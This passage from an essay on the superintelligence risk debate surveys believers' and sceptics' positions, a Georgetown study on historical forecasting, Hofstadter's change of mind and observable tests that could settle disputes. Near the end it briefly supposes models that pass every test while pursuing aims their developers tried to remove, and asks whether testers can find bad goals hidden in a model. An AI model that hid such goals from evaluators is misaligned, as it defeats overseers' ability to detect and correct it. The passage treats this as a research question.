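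Ben sees no point in safety research, because he thinks a fast superintelligence would be a disaster whatever researchers did. He should want a ban, but since he thinks the ban will probably prove unnecessary, he should want it to leave ordinary AI alone. A law that took effect only when AI reached an agreed warning level would suit him, if that level left enough time to act.

Anna and Ben would appear to agree in a survey that asked only for a total. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half put the chance of human extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or more, and 72% said safety research should have a higher priority. Anna would agree with the 72%, but Ben would have no reason to.

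Ben's estimate of 1.0 is also a mistake, because under the rules of probability no evidence can lower it. He could watch developers control one powerful system after another and learn nothing from it. Anyone who says that superintelligence would kill everyone should give that claim a probability below 1.0.

### How much of the quarrel is about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University argue that the disagreement is mainly about history and how technology changes, and much less about the technology itself. They group people by whether they expect AI to transform society, not by whether they think it would be good or bad. "Transformationalists" think human-level AI is coming soon and will change society profoundly, while "skeptics" doubt it. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky are both transformationalists by this division.

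Each camp has bolder and more cautious members. Kurzweil considers the transformation inevitable, while Bostrom considers it likely. Among the sceptics, Modis extrapolates long historical trends, but the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu distrust such forecasts altogether. Acemoglu limits his own estimates of AI's economic effects to ten years.

Fisher and Severini think the dispute rests on three questions whose answers science cannot prove: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and people could recognise it, how long a period forecasters should consider, and whether new ideas will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them back. They give good examples of how badly historical curves can mislead. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction, extended it to human thought, and predicted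 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. On the other side, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but it has reached about 92%.

Ideas about historical trends can also influence forecasts that don't appear to use them. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts instead, but Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had absorbed the same ideas about acceleration. Only 31% of the people surveyed replied, and about 68% of those who did came from conferences run by the people who conducted the survey.

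The study explains the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis very well, but it explains less about the other disputes in the table above. Penrose and Yudkowsky disagree about what computers can do, and Pinker and Yudkowsky disagree about how a machine would behave. Neither dispute depends much on the history of technology. History matters most to the question of speed. Even there, researchers can try to measure whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, and companies released most of the relevant data after the study appeared in January 2025.

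Fisher and Severini say that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must show that history follows a constant pattern and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This asks too much of believers, because Good's argument predicts a break with the past and so depends on neither claim. Sceptics who compare AI with electricity, however, rely on the old pattern continuing.

Some of the disagreement may come from temperament. Fisher and Severini quote Hinton as saying that he worries about extinction partly because he is "mildly depressed". They want philosophers and historians to have a larger part in the debate.

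### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), is the best-known sceptic to have changed his mind. He always thought computers could match human intelligence in principle, but expected it to take hundreds of years. In 2022 he took part in an email debate about larger language models. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* places him with Pinker, Marcus and Davis, who were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. That June he published some of the blunders in *The Economist*. In one, GPT-3 was asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016.

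A year later, Hofstadter told an interviewer that his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines would soon eclipse humanity (*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*). Part of him expected this in five years, part of him in twenty, and part of him had no idea. He pointed to goals he had thought out of reach, from beating the best chess and Go players to translating and writing poetry. He thought AI might conceivably destroy humanity. If it did not, he feared it would become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

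He was surprised partly because he had believed that deep thought needs loops, in which signals travel back through a network, whereas a language model passes signals in one direction only. Commenters on the transcript pointed out that the model adds each word it produces to its input and then rereads the whole text, which is a kind of loop. His theory of thought may therefore have been less wrong than he feared.

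Hofstadter had mainly changed his mind about how fast AI would advance, and he still did not admire the models. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that days after the interview appeared, he described a text GPT-4 had written in his voice as "a travesty from top to bottom". He had already been terrified years earlier, when a program's imitation of Chopin fooled members of a music faculty, because it threatened what he most valued about human beings. By 2023 he thought the threat might be only years away.

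He had defended his old view for decades and gained nothing by giving it up, so his testimony deserves more weight than an executive's. It is good evidence that AI had advanced faster than a well-informed sceptic expected, but weaker evidence about what comes next, since he offered no new argument and said he had no way of knowing the date.

Singal describes Yudkowsky as a defector from the optimists' camp. As a young man, Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He still thinks it can be built, but he no longer believes that a more intelligent machine would naturally be kinder.

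### What should change their minds

Pinker suggested in his open letter that bets should be about predictions people can verify. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the RAND Corporation, told the L.A. Times that forecasts of extinction fail this test. He considers them "prophecies", because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He is right that nobody can test human extinction in advance, but people can observe many of the earlier steps.

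People who doubt that superintelligence is possible should reconsider if an AI takes over a job nobody trained it for, such as directing a research institute, and does it better than the best people for a year. Believers should become less confident if some important ability, such as judging which research is worth doing, stays below human level through several more generations of models despite large increases in computing power.

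On speed, sceptics should become less confident if software improvements arrive faster and faster while staff and chips stay constant, and believers should if the improvements take longer and longer. Whether an intelligence explosion happens by a predicted date is a poorer test. Pinker points out that *AI 2027*, when published, gave 2027 as the most likely year, though its writers' median dates were later. Suppose a believer gives an explosion in 2027 a 20% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. A year without an explosion would favour the sceptic by only 0.99 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1, while an explosion would favour the believer by 20 to 1.

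People who trust ordinary safety engineering should worry more if models that pass every test go on to pursue aims their developers had tried to remove, especially if more capable models do so more often. Pessimists should worry less if outside testers can reliably find bad goals deliberately hidden in a model, and can still do so as models become more capable. Yudkowsky would answer that success with weak systems proves little about one strong enough to kill everyone. Such success would be imperfect evidence, but pessimists would be wrong to give it no weight.

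Disagreements about policy are partly testable too. Two governments could agree that each would secretly set up a data centre for the other's inspectors to find. Supporters of a worldwide halt would have to explain how they could enforce one if the inspectors failed, and opponents could no longer dismiss a treaty as unenforceable if the inspectors succeeded. The charge that talk of extinction is a distraction would become more convincing if legislators who took up that risk then dropped their bills on jobs and privacy, and less convincing if they still passed those bills.
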